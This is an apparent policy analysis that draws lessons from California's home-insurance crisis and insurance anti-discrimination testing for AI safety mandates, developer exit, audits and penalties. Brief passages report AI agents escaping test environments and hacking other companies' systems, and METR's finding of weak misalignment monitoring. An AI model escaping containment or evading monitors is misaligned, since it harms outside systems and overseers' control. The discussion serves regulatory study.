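In Massachusetts, car insurers entered the market after the state loosened its control of prices. Until 2008 the state set the premiums that every car insurer charged, and several of the largest national companies stayed away. In April 2008 it began to let insurers set their own premiums, subject to review. Progressive entered that year, Geico followed in 2009, and others came later. But the state still banned pricing by credit score, sex, marital status, occupation, education and home ownership. Since these companies entered despite the bans, it was probably the state's control of prices that had kept them out.

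The European ban on pricing insurance by sex didn't cause many insurers to leave the market. The ban covered the whole EU, drivers had to buy insurance anyway, and insurers could raise their overall prices to cover any losses.

The insurers that left had usually faced several problems at once. Their customers could wait to buy cover until they expected to claim, and the insurers could not raise prices enough or soon enough to make up for it. The market was often small enough to give up. Leaving is also easier when an insurer has somewhere better to do business, and American insurers usually do, because one state's rule doesn't apply to their business in the other 49.

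### Why California's home insurers pulled back

California is a large market that is hard to ignore, yet its home insurers have been pulling back for years. Until the end of 2024, they could not set prices with wildfire catastrophe models, which simulate fires using data on terrain, vegetation and wind. The California Assembly Insurance Committee's *California Department of Insurance* (2026) explains that they had to use an average of at least 20 years of past catastrophe losses. They also could not charge customers for reinsurance, which insurers buy to cover their own very large losses.

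Suppose an insurer's wildfire losses were $100 million a year for 18 years and then $1 billion a year for two. The 20-year average is $190 million. If a hotter climate and new building have raised the expected loss to $400 million a year, an insurer whose premiums are based on that average can collect less than half of what it needs. The average would reach $400 million only after several more years of billion-dollar losses.

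Insurers could still use the models for other decisions. A company whose model predicted heavy losses in a hillside town could not raise its statewide rates to match, but it could stop renewing policies in the town. By barring insurers from using the models to set rates, the rule gave them a reason to use the models to choose customers instead.

Seven of California's twelve largest home insurers have paused or restricted new business. State Farm, the largest, has sold no new home policies there since 2023. Homeowners whom no ordinary insurer will cover can turn to the FAIR Plan, an insurer of last resort that the state created and insurance companies run. It covers only fire and often costs more than an ordinary policy. Munce reports in *Is California's home insurance market shifting out of crisis?* that the plan insured just under 320,600 homes in September 2023 and nearly 646,900 at the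 end of 2025. By March 2026 it wrote nearly 10 percent of the state's residential policies, according to Insurance Journal's *Even Low-Risk Homes Are Caught Up in California's Climate Insurance Crisis* (2026). In some fire-prone places, such as Malibu and Truckee, it insures half of all homes, according to KQED.

The FAIR Plan also makes it more expensive for insurers to stay in California, because those that stay help pay claims on homes their rivals have dropped. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, it collected $1 billion from its member insurers to pay claims. Each member pays according to its share of the market, so a company with a tenth of the market would owe $100 million. The company may recover up to half of that from its own customers if the commissioner agrees.

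### Models in return for cover

In September 2023 California's insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, offered insurers a bargain called the Sustainable Insurance Strategy. They could use catastrophe models to set rates and pass some of their reinsurance costs on to customers if they promised to cover more homes in "distressed" areas, where wildfire risk is high and many people depend on the FAIR Plan. The rules became final in December 2024, and the state approved the first model in July 2025.

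Under the main target, an insurer's market share in distressed areas had to be at least 85 percent of its statewide share. A company that insured 100 of every 1,000 homes in California would have to insure 85 of every 1,000 in those areas. But the regulations offered easier options. An insurer could increase its policies in distressed areas by 5 percent, or take the same number of customers from the FAIR Plan. A company that already met the 85 percent target didn't have to add any policies.

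The first insurers that had to grow all chose the 5 percent growth option. For Mercury, this meant 2,107 new policies within two years, while the 85 percent target would have required more than 28,600. These figures imply that Mercury's share of the distressed areas was only about half its statewide share. Mercury said that faster growth could strain its ability to pay claims, a reasonable concern for an insurer in wildfire country. It planned to add 6,242 policies, about three times its legal minimum, but the state can enforce only the minimum.

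The first six insurers promised 8,111 policies, according to *FAIR Plan Enrollment Spikes 20K in 4th Quarter* by Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that has opposed the bargain from the start. Munce's figure for the same companies is about 13,250 because it includes Mercury's higher target and an offer by another insurer, CSAA, to cover about 1,000 FAIR Plan customers. In the last three months of 2025 alone, the FAIR Plan grew by 21,859 residential policies.

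Consumer Watchdog also found a weakness in the baseline. Four of the six insurers had promised 6,004 new policies between them, but since 2023 they had dropped 20,510 in the same areas. The 5 percent applies to the policies an insurer has when it makes the promise. A company that cut its policies from 20,000 to 15,000 before accepting the bargain would have to add only 750, leaving it with 4,250 fewer than it started with.

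By September 2026 the group had counted 12,189 promised policies, while insurers had requested or won $571 million in rate increases. Sumagaysay (2026), in *Insurers say they're starting to write new California homeowner policies*, reports that only five of the ten companies seeking increases had promised to sell more policies. The increases come to about $47,000 for each promised policy, but that figure overstates what the new policies cost, since higher rates also pay for the rising risk of homes the companies already cover. The insurance department called the analysis "incomplete and premature" but had not yet published its own count of new policies, which would have been the best reply.

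### Results to late 2026

The department counts slower growth in the FAIR Plan as success, and by that measure the market has improved. The plan grew by 35,000 to 50,000 policies a quarter from 2024 to September 2025, but by only about 16,000 in the first quarter of 2026, according to the California Department of Insurance's *California's second largest home insurer joins Sustainable Insurance Strategy* (2026). Growth fell again in the second quarter, to 12,305 policies. The department's *FAIR Plan growth slows below 2%* (2026) reports that 11 groups of home insurers had by then promised to stay and grow. Farmers, the state's second largest home insurer, had removed its monthly cap on new customers.

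In October the number of residential FAIR Plan policies fell by 4,951, the first monthly decline on record. Insurance Journal's *California FAIR Plan Residential Enrollment Declines* (2026) reports that 17,492 policies left the plan, the most in at least 16 months, so about 12,500 joined, compared with between 15,400 and 22,100 in each month of the previous year. The improvement came from both more departures and fewer new policies, but the plan still took on more policies that month than Consumer Watchdog could find promised in nearly two years.

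One month is little evidence, and the figures don't show where the 17,492 went. Some homeowners will have found an ordinary insurer, which was the bargain's purpose. Others may have sold their homes, gone without insurance or bought from a surplus-lines insurer. Surplus-lines insurers sell cover that ordinary insurers won't, and the state doesn't regulate their prices and policies in the usual way. They had only 0.4 percent of California's market in 2023, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists the state among the four where such policies are growing fastest. A regulator who counted only departures from the FAIR Plan would record a move to a surplus-lines insurer as a success.

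Two of the biggest insurers have yet to return. In 2024 an Allstate executive told regulators that the company would start selling new policies "tomorrow" if the new rules were already in force. In December 2026, two years after the rules became final, the state was still reviewing Allstate's application. State Farm agreed to a settlement that let it keep a 17 percent rate increase but allowed no further rate changes to take effect before 2027. The company said it needed time to rebuild its finances before taking new customers.

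The bargain may not last. *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms* (Jergler, 2026) reports that Jane Kim, who won the election for commissioner in November, will review it. Kim would rather have the state insure homes against wildfire. Under the plan described in *New California insurance commissioner has a bold plan for state-run wildfire insurance* (ABC News, 2026), private companies would pass the $3 billion to $6 billion a year they collect for wildfire cover to a public fund, and every home would be guaranteed cover. Insurers could no longer withdraw from wildfire risk, because the state would carry it. The legislature and governor would have to agree to the plan.

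### How much the model ban mattered

The ban on models was only one reason insurers pulled back. Fires also became more destructive and rebuilding more expensive. The California Department of Insurance's *Natural Catastrophe Resiliency Study Information and Recommendations* (2026) adds that builders had put many more homes in dangerous places, and estimates that over four million now stand where housing meets wildland. Insurers also needed the state's approval before every rate increase, which often took much longer than the 60 days the law provides for.

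Insurers blame the regulations. InsuranceNewsNet's *California's property insurance apocalypse* cites an industry figure that insurers paid out $1.15 in claims for every dollar of premium over ten years. Testimony to the California Senate Insurance Committee disputes this with profit figures, and adds that homeowners in states such as Iowa, New Jersey, Colorado and Louisiana also pay more and struggle to find coverage. Even if the industry's figure is right, it shows only that prices were too low. An insurer would have lost money in the same way if the state had allowed the models but taken two years to approve the resulting prices.

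Insurers worked under California's historical-average rule for decades without leaving. The rule began to hurt them when past losses became a poor guide to future fires, so its effect depended on the fire losses. Even then, CSAA, California Casualty and Liberty Mutual never stopped selling in the state, under the same rules as other insurers. Florida has long let insurers price hurricane risk with approved models, and many still left or failed.

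In the first applications under the bargain, all six insurers asked for increases of about 6.9 percent, although their customers and wildfire risks differed. If the models had determined the increases, the numbers should have varied. The companies stayed just below 7 percent because a request at or above that level allows more public scrutiny and can take longer. At least for these insurers, the approval process seems to have limited prices more than the lack of a model did.

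The ban on models probably made the withdrawals worse but is unlikely to have caused them by itself. Nobody can tell from later events how much the ban contributed, because the bargain brought in models, reinsurance costs and faster reviews at nearly the same time. A regulator who wants to learn from such a reform should introduce its parts separately, or start them at different times for different companies.

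### Costs that move to other states

An insurer can also stay in a strict state and recover its losses elsewhere. The economists Sangmin Oh, Ishita Sen and Ana-Maria Tenekedjieva studied this in home insurance, classing states by the gap between the rate increases insurers requested and those regulators approved. In strict states, rates rose too little after heavy losses. Insurers with losses in those states then raised their rates in less strict states more than other insurers there did. Losses in the less strict states had no such effect on rates in the strict ones.

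A homeowner in a loosely regulated state may therefore pay for storms or fires in a strictly regulated one. The strict state's regulator sees low prices at home and may conclude that the rule costs little, because the people paying for it live in other states. Insurers can shift only so much of the cost this way, since one that raises its rates too far in the loosely regulated states will lose customers to companies with no losses to recover.

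If a law required an expensive monitor for users in one country, an AI developer could similarly raise its prices everywhere to cover the cost. It could also move its best safety engineers to the regulated version of its product and neglect the version it sells elsewhere. Nobody has measured whether developers do this. An agency could look for it by comparing the safeguards in both versions before and after the rule takes effect.

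### Which AI rules a developer would leave over

Some of the conditions that drove insurers out are missing in AI. No regulator caps AI developers' prices, so developers can pass on part of the cost of required safety measures. When a developer leaves, its competitors can also take its customers, which makes staying more profitable, whereas each insurer's departure from California made staying more expensive for the others.

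A developer may leave a market if obeying a rule costs more than it earns there, which depends partly on whether it can limit the safeguard to that market. Suppose a developer earns $200 million a year in a small state, $3 billion in the EU and $20 billion worldwide, and a safeguard reduces profits by 5 percent wherever it applies. The developer can limit a conversation monitor to users in the small state, where it would cost $10 million, so it stays. Data filtering changes the model for every user and would cost $1 billion, so the developer would rather give up the small state. It would still accept the same rule from the EU. It could also train a second model, if that cost less. A small jurisdiction should therefore regulate how companies use models within its borders and leave rules on training to larger jurisdictions, unless it can act with them.

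A firm's departure also means something different in AI. The District of Columbia wanted its residents to have insurance, so its law failed when insurers left. A safety rule that keeps a dangerous model off the market may have achieved its purpose. But the model may still endanger people in the country that made the rule when someone uses it in another country or inside the developer's own offices.

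### How AI developers leave

Companies have already withheld AI products from the EU. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its models that handle images there, and Apple delayed a set of AI features for iPhones until the following spring. Both blamed European rules, mainly those on personal data and competition. These cases show that large companies will hold a product back from a market of about 450 million people, at least for a while, but they are weaker evidence about how companies would respond to a safety mandate.

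A short withdrawal can end in a compromise. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. About four weeks later it restored the service with an age check and new ways for people to object to the use of their data. The authority got most of what it asked for, probably because the changes were cheap and OpenAI wanted the customers.

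Internal deployment is harder to deal with. Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. A law that applies on release would not cover such a model, but the company could still get much of the benefit by using it to write code, run experiments and build its successor. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Similarly, California's rule on catastrophe models covered only the prices insurers submitted for approval, and insurers used the models to decide which homes to drop.

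Firms can also avoid regulation through exemptions for research. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, and the European Commission reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think the exemption puts such tests outside the Act. The drafters presumably had in mind experiments that affect nobody outside the laboratory, and a test in which an agent breaks into another company's computers plainly doesn't fit that description.

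A developer can also train a model abroad. This is easier than moving an insurance business, since an engineer in one country can run computers in another. But it avoids only laws that apply based on where a model is trained. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model.

A mandate can also drive customers away from a developer that stays in the market, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the safeguards a company would have to apply to its own service. In December 2026 the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If closed models improve by 12 points a year on some test, a three-month lead is worth 3 points, and a mandate that lowered their scores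 by 5 points would put the free model ahead on that test.

This limits the alignment tax that one country can impose on released models before customers have a reason to switch. The limit is rough because many businesses would accept a slightly weaker model in return for technical support and someone to blame when it fails, and because running a large model themselves would require expensive computers. But the customers who most want to avoid a safeguard are the most likely to switch, much as the riskiest homes end up with insurers of last resort.

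### Remedies

When developers train models abroad, the most practical remedy is to make safety a condition of selling in the market. The regulator then needs only the power to keep non-compliant products out, not power over foreign computers. This works best in a large market, where developers don't want to lose the customers. It doesn't reach models that a company never sells, and it can do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

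For internal deployment, the law has to start earlier than release. California's SB 53 already makes large developers report on the risks of using their own models internally. A mandate could go further:

*Every safeguard required for a released model is also required once the developer uses the model for its own work, including AI research. Tests are exempt only while the model cannot reach any system outside the test.*

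The second sentence keeps a research exemption, because developers have to be able to study a dangerous model with its safeguards switched off, but ends it where outsiders could be hurt. Enforcement is difficult because an agency can buy and test a released model but needs access to the company to examine an internal one. In practice, enforcement falls to the government of the country where the developer or its computers are located. If the United States doesn't regulate internal use by American companies, the EU can do little about it except make access a condition of selling in Europe.

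An international agreement would address most forms of exit at once, because firms would have fewer places to go. The European ban on pricing insurance by sex had some of this advantage, since it bound insurers in every member state from the same day. An agreement on AI would need the United States and China but not every country, because few have companies that can train a leading model. If it left out open-weight models, users could easily switch to those. It could also take years to negotiate, and a country that waited for it would have no protection in the meantime. It therefore makes more sense to start with a rule on market access, written so that other countries can copy it.

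The last remedy is to offer developers something they want in return for staying and accepting the safeguard, as California did with insurers. A government might offer faster permits for data centres, access to public medical records for research, or permission to give approved biologists a model with fewer restrictions. The developer would promise specific safeguards in all its products, including those it uses internally. Unlike a subsidy, these permissions need not cost much public money, and the government can withdraw them.

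California's experience suggests how to write the promise. The baseline should predate the negotiations, or a developer could halve its safety testing and then promise a 5 percent increase. The main commitment should have no easier alternative, since Mercury chose 2,107 policies when the other option was 28,600. At least once a quarter, the agency should publish what each company has delivered, in figures that outsiders can check. The permission should expire automatically unless the agency confirms that the developer has kept its promise, because California's insurers could charge the higher rates as soon as the state approved them but had two years to write the policies.

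The government also has to find out what is keeping developers away before it offers a concession. California let insurers use catastrophe models, as they had asked to do for years, but State Farm still isn't selling new policies. A developer that says it is withholding a model because of a safety rule might really be short of computing power or worried about a privacy lawsuit. The government could ask for a written commitment to release the model by a certain date if the rule changes. If the company won't sign, the rule probably isn't the main obstacle.

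## Testing compliance and setting penalties

A regulator can enforce a rule only if it can detect violations. To find out whether an insurer's prices rely on a proxy for a protected trait such as race, it needs the prices, the variables used to set them, the cost of claims, and some record of which customers have the trait. Comparing quotes for customers who differ only in that trait won't reveal a proxy. The record is usually missing because few insurers ask customers about their race. Colorado and New York have both looked for ways to test insurers without it.

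### Colorado's law and the test it still lacks

A 2021 Colorado law, SB 21-169, forbids insurers from using outside consumer data in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability or several other traits. The ban covers data such as credit history, shopping habits and social media activity, as well as algorithms that use it. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), insurers must tell the insurance commissioner which sources they use and how. They must also run a system for detecting discrimination, and their chief risk officer must attest that they apply it continuously. The commissioner may investigate any use of such data, but must give insurers a reasonable time to correct a problem.

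The legislature left the tests to later rules. Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023) describes the rule that the state proposed for life insurers in September 2023. Under the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, an insurer would estimate each applicant's race, then check whether it refused Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants more often than white ones, or charged them more per $1,000 of cover. The comparison could control for age, gender, tobacco use, and policy type and size. If the insurer found a statistically significant gap of at least 5 percentage points in approvals, or 5 percent in premiums, it would have to search for the variable responsible.

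Small insurers would pass more easily because a gap triggers further testing only if it is both large and statistically significant. Suppose an insurer approves 80 of 100 white applicants and 70 of 100 Black applicants. This 10-point gap is twice the threshold, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 10 percent of the time. The draft requires that probability to be below 5 percent, so the insurer would face no further testing.

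Colorado has not adopted this draft or any other testing rule. In October 2025 it extended its internal governance rules from life insurers to car and health insurers, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025). That month the Colorado Division of Insurance excused life insurers from describing their tests in their 2024 and 2025 reports, but expected them to do so in later reports (*Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004*, 2025). The Division dropped that expectation in a new version of the bulletin in June 2026. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* explains that life, car and health insurers need not describe any such testing until the state adopts a rule. Five years after the law passed, Colorado requires insurers to have a system for finding discrimination but has no standard test of whether the system works.

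### Estimating race from names and addresses

The draft's method for estimating race is Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). For each racial group, the insurer multiplies three numbers:

share of people with this surname who belong to the group × share of the group with this first name × share of the group living in this area

It then divides each result by the total for all groups, which gives a probability for each.

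In a simplified example with only two groups, 60 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40 percent are white. Her area is home to 1 in 10,000 of the Black population and 3 in 10,000 of the white population. Multiplying the surname and area figures gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for Black and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for white, so the chance that she is Black is 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.2), or 33 percent. If her first name is four times as common among Black people as among white people, the 0.6 becomes 2.4 and the estimate rises to 67 percent.

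*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) checked the method on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race when they registered. The method classified about 65 percent of the 433,825 Black voters as Black and about 32 percent as white.

Such errors mix the groups and tend to shrink the measured gap between them. Suppose white customers pay $100 on average and Black customers pay $107. If a quarter of the people classified as Black are really white, the measured average for Black customers is $105.25. If a tenth of those classified as white are really Black, the measured average for white customers is $100.70. The measured gap is then about 4.5 percent, which is below Colorado's threshold, even though the true gap is 7 percent.

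The errors can also exaggerate a gap. Xin and colleagues assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for people of the same age and sex in the same postal area. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' by stated race and $3.42 higher by estimated race, although mixing alone would have reduced the gap to $1.71. The method relies on addresses, and its mistakes were related to local prices. This data set probably overstates the problem, since its premiums vary only by area, age and sex. Even so, a regulator should measure the method's errors on people whose race is known before setting a threshold.

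### New York's guidance

New York's Department of Financial Services took a less prescriptive approach in its Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024. The letter covers the use of AI and outside data in pricing and in decisions about whom to insure. *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2024) describes its three steps. First, an insurer checks whether its system disproportionately harms a protected group among similar customers. If it does, the insurer looks for a legitimate and lawful reason for the disparity, and must change the system if there is none. If there is a reason, the insurer must still search for a less discriminatory method that would meet its business needs, and repeat the search every year.

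Insurers are supposed to do this before they use a system and again after any major change. But the department sets no threshold for an unacceptable gap and doesn't expect insurers to collect new data about customers. It mentions the surname-and-address method without endorsing it. Insurers can therefore choose both the measure and the threshold, although the department may examine their choices.

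New York is stricter about suppliers. An insurer that buys a model remains responsible for it and can't rely only on the seller's assurances. Where possible, its contract should include a right to audit the seller and a duty on the seller to cooperate with regulators. An AI law could use the same contract terms for companies that build products on another developer's model.

### The coefficient test, step by step

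Once a test finds a gap, the regulator has to find out which variable is acting as a proxy. Colorado's draft would compare the variable's coefficient, or weight in a pricing model, with and without the protected trait:

1. Fit a model of the insurer's prices using the suspect variable and the accepted risk factors, but not the protected trait. Call the suspect variable's coefficient φ.
2. Add the protected trait and fit the model again. Call the new coefficient φ′.
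3. Calculate the relative shift, (φ − φ′) / φ.
4. Divide φ − φ′ by its standard error, which measures how much it would vary between samples. Call the result *z*.

If the variable was a proxy for the trait, its coefficient shrinks when the model also includes the trait. In the simulation by Aseervatham and colleagues, the coefficient shifted by 23 percent.

Huang and Hooker (2026) ran the test on 34 Illinois car insurers in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*. The news organisation ProPublica had collected the insurers' quotes for one imaginary driver, a 30-year-old teacher with a clean record, across 923 postal areas. The suspect variable was the average cost of claims in each area, and the trait was whether at least half of the residents were not white. At Metropolitan Property and Casualty, adding the trait moved the variable's coefficient by about 0.033, or 12.5 percent. The usual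 standard error was 0.0245, which gives a *z* of 1.34, below the 1.645 needed for significance.

Huang and Hooker show that the usual formula is wrong here because it treats the two models as independent. Both use the same quotes, so their errors largely cancel, much as a faulty scale still gives the right weight for a hat if you weigh yourself with and without it. The correct formula subtracts the shared part:

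variance of (φ − φ′) = variance of φ + variance of φ′ − 2 × covariance of φ and φ′

This reduced Metropolitan's standard error to 0.0021 and raised *z* to 15.73. The shift was significant at all 34 companies under the corrected formula and at none under the usual one. Huang and Hooker also required a shift of more than 10 percent, which left 16 companies. Colorado's draft has no such tolerance and treats any difference in a coefficient as unfair discrimination, so all 34 would fail. The same quotes can therefore produce 0, 16 or 34 violations, depending on the formula and the tolerance, which few legislators would think to specify.

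The results don't prove that any of the 16 insurers discriminated. The researchers chose the 10 percent cut-off, which separated a company with a shift of 10.2 percent from one with 9.3 percent. The data describe neighbourhoods, and the claims figures are from 2012 to 2014 while the quotes are from 2017. The test also uses prices, so a shift doesn't show that anybody paid more than their risk justified. A regulator should treat a shift as a reason to demand the insurer's claims records. If the records confirm that a variable is a proxy for a trait, the insurer can keep the variable and average out the trait's effect, as Pope and Sydnor proposed.

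### Who has to prove what

In an ordinary significance test, a company passes unless the data show a violation, so it benefits from little data. Huang and Hooker reverse the burden of proof. The regulator sets a tolerance, and a company passes only if the whole range of plausible values for the gap lies within it. With a tolerance of 5 percent, an estimated gap of 3 percent, give or take 1, passes, and a gap of 9 percent, give or take 2, fails. A gap of 3 percent, give or take 4, is inconclusive, and the regulator asks for more data.

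This would suit AI safety tests too. If the limit is one harmful answer per 100 requests, 100 trials without one are not enough to show that a model complies, because a model exactly at the limit would get the same result 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). With 300 trials, that chance falls to about 5 percent. These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble the requests that matter.

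### Using sensitive data without exposing it

Better tests need better data on protected traits, and customers may not trust an insurer with it. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026) propose in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* that a trusted third party hold the data, deliberately scrambled. Suppose each customer's recorded sex has a 90 percent chance of being correct. If 400 of 1,000 customers are women, about 420 will be recorded as women (360 correctly and 60 wrongly). Anyone who knows the error rate can recover the true share, (0.42 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.40, but can't be sure about any one person. In their simulations, accuracy fell slightly when the records were 80 percent correct and much more at 70 percent. At 50 percent, the records would contain no information about customers' sex.

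Another method splits each answer in two. In the hiring system described in *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), job applicants can tell a third party their protected traits after applying. If a trait has the code 3, the third party might pick the random number 58, keep it, and give the employer −55, so that the two numbers add up to 3. The trait can't be worked out from either number alone, but the two organisations can jointly calculate fairness measures without reconstructing any person's answer. The system leaves out applicants who don't answer, so the results depend on who volunteers. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) identifies the difficulty of explaining such systems to non-experts as one of the main obstacles to their use.

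Companies also want to protect their models. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, and *Certified but Private* (2026) uses such proofs to let a company show that a neural network has a certain property while keeping its parameters secret. An earlier method became exponentially slower as networks grew. These proofs work for properties that can be stated mathematically, such as that a small change in the input won't change the output. Nobody can yet state "will not help build a weapon" that precisely, so AI regulators will still need access to the model.

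### What outsiders can see of an AI model

Anyone can question a public chatbot, and those with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and test it thoroughly. Independent evaluators of a closed model mostly see what the developer agrees to show them. They may not get the version without safeguards, the training data, or records of how the company uses the model internally.

The evaluation group METR had more access than most when it reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently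 ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR agreed with the conclusion but did not find the evidence strong enough to establish it. Under Huang and Hooker's three verdicts, this would be a request for more evidence. METR's main reason for agreeing weakens as models improve, so a regulator that relied on such a review should let the approval lapse when the developer has a substantially more capable model. Anyone who had read only the public version would have rated the monitoring more highly than METR did.

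METR needed Anthropic's cooperation, but the European Commission can now require it. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since August 2, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The AI Act lets the Commission request access to a model, including source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. According to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on December 4, the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, over the agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. It is too early to judge how well the Commission will use these powers.

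### Who pays the auditor

Few governments have enough experts to test every model, so several American proposals rely on private verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk. Connecticut has set up a pilot scheme with up to five such organisations, whose certificates would help a developer in court without giving it full immunity. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than officials, and that competition will keep their standards up to date.

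Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would usually choose and pay the verifier. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies issuing securities could shop for a favourable rating. Ball expects the threat of losing their licences to keep verifiers strict, but Weil replies that a government able to judge verifiers well would hardly need them. Weil's reply goes too far, because a government agency could check verifiers by repeating one audit in ten, which would take far fewer experts than doing every audit itself.

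Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance and have insurers check for dangers. Insurers would have a reason to be accurate because they would pay for damage from any danger they overlooked. Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on electrical goods, began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers who wanted honest assessments of electricity. Policies would last a year, and a large new training run or the release of a model's weights would prompt a new assessment. Insurers have covered satellites and nuclear reactors without a long record of losses, so the lack of data on AI accidents need not prevent them from insuring AI developers.

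But an insurer can lose no more than its capital. Weil accepts that premiums would not reflect the risk of an extreme catastrophe, because no insurer could pay for one. Weil therefore wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones. The government would still oversee the largest risks. Every leading developer might also have to help pay if one of them caused a disaster, as American nuclear operators do, which would give each a financial interest in its rivals' safety.

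For a mandate aimed at catastrophic risk, insurance can therefore supplement an audit but not replace it. A simpler protection is to have developers pay a fee to the regulator, which chooses the auditor. The auditor's next job would no longer depend on pleasing the company it inspects. The regulator might choose badly or too slowly, but it would have no financial reason to want a lenient result.

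### When evasion pays

A company that cares only about money will evade a rule when:

gain from evasion > penalty × chance of detection

The EU's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The table shows what such a developer could expect to gain or lose by leaving out a safeguard, depending on the safeguard's cost. The costs and detection rates are illustrative, and the table assumes the maximum fine throughout.

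| Chance of detection | Expected fine | Safeguard costs €40 million | Safeguard costs €200 million | Safeguard costs €1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €30 million | +€10 million | +€170 million | +€970 million |
| 10% | €60 million | −€20 million | +€140 million | +€940 million |
| 25% | €150 million | −€110 million | +€50 million | +€850 million |
| 50% | €300 million | −€260 million | −€100 million | +€700 million |
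| 100% | €600 million | −€560 million | −€400 million | +€400 million |

A detection rate of about 7 percent is enough to deter companies from evading the cheapest safeguard, but the rate must be 33 percent for the €200 million one. The fine can't deter evasion of the most expensive safeguard even if the Commission catches every case. More generally, if the chance of detection is 25 percent, a fine of 3 percent of turnover deters evasion only of safeguards that cost less than 0.75 percent of turnover.

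Evasion is more attractive when a developer can continue it for longer before anyone could catch it. Leaving out the €40 million-a-year safeguard for three years saves €120 million and raises the detection rate needed for deterrence to 20 percent. The law should therefore add the whole gain to the fine. American penalties are much lower. California's SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, so the penalty for a single violation would do little to deter a developer that saves $40 million.

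Higher fines and better detection deter equally well in this formula, but their drawbacks differ in practice. A very large fine does great harm if the regulator is wrong, and the Illinois insurers show how much a verdict can depend on one statistical formula. Better detection costs public money but reveals honest mistakes. The AI Act allows these fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, so regulators should require specific tests in advance. They could then more easily show that a developer that skipped the tests was negligent.

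### Sanctions other than fines

Colorado's draft would let the state order an insurer to stop a practice, or suspend its licence. The Commission's closest equivalent is to restrict a model's sale. A developer that sells €3 billion a year in the EU would lose €250 million in sales for each month off the market, so the revenue lost in three months could exceed the maximum fine. But many businesses might depend on the model by then, and the Commission would be reluctant to cut them off. It could instead order the developer to block new customers, switch off the dangerous function or pay for an outside monitor.

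For a catastrophic risk, these restrictions should apply while the developer fixes the problem, because a grace period like the one Colorado gives insurers would be too dangerous. A senior executive should also have to attest personally that required safeguards are running, as Colorado's chief risk officers do. Knowingly signing a false statement should carry a penalty, since a fine that a company can easily afford may still worry the executive who signs.

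Employees often know about a violation long before an inspector does, especially when a company uses a model only internally. If inspections have a 10 percent chance of finding a violation and employees have an independent 30 percent chance of reporting it, the combined chance of detection is 37 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.7). In the table's example, that would make it unprofitable to leave out the €200 million safeguard.

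SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and the EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act. An AI law should extend this protection to contractors and outside evaluators, and override any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from talking to the regulator. It should also give them a secure way to submit technical evidence, so they can raise concerns without publishing dangerous details or trade secrets.

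Protection from dismissal may not be enough to persuade employees to report a violation if their shares in the company would lose value as a result. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. At 10 percent, a €600 million fine would bring an informant €60 million. Such sums may attract weak or malicious claims, so the regulator should pay only when the information leads to a proven violation.

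## A worked example: keeping hazardous biology text out of training data

Suppose a law required AI developers to remove text useful for making biological weapons before they train a model. The rule would resemble a ban on a rating factor, because both forbid an input to prevent a particular use of it. Researchers have already trained models with and without such text, so a regulator can estimate part of the alignment tax in advance.

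### How data filtering works

A language model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. A developer can filter this collection by using software to score each document for hazardous content, then removing every document that scores above a chosen cut-off. A stricter cut-off removes more hazardous documents, but also more harmless ones on related subjects, such as vaccines.

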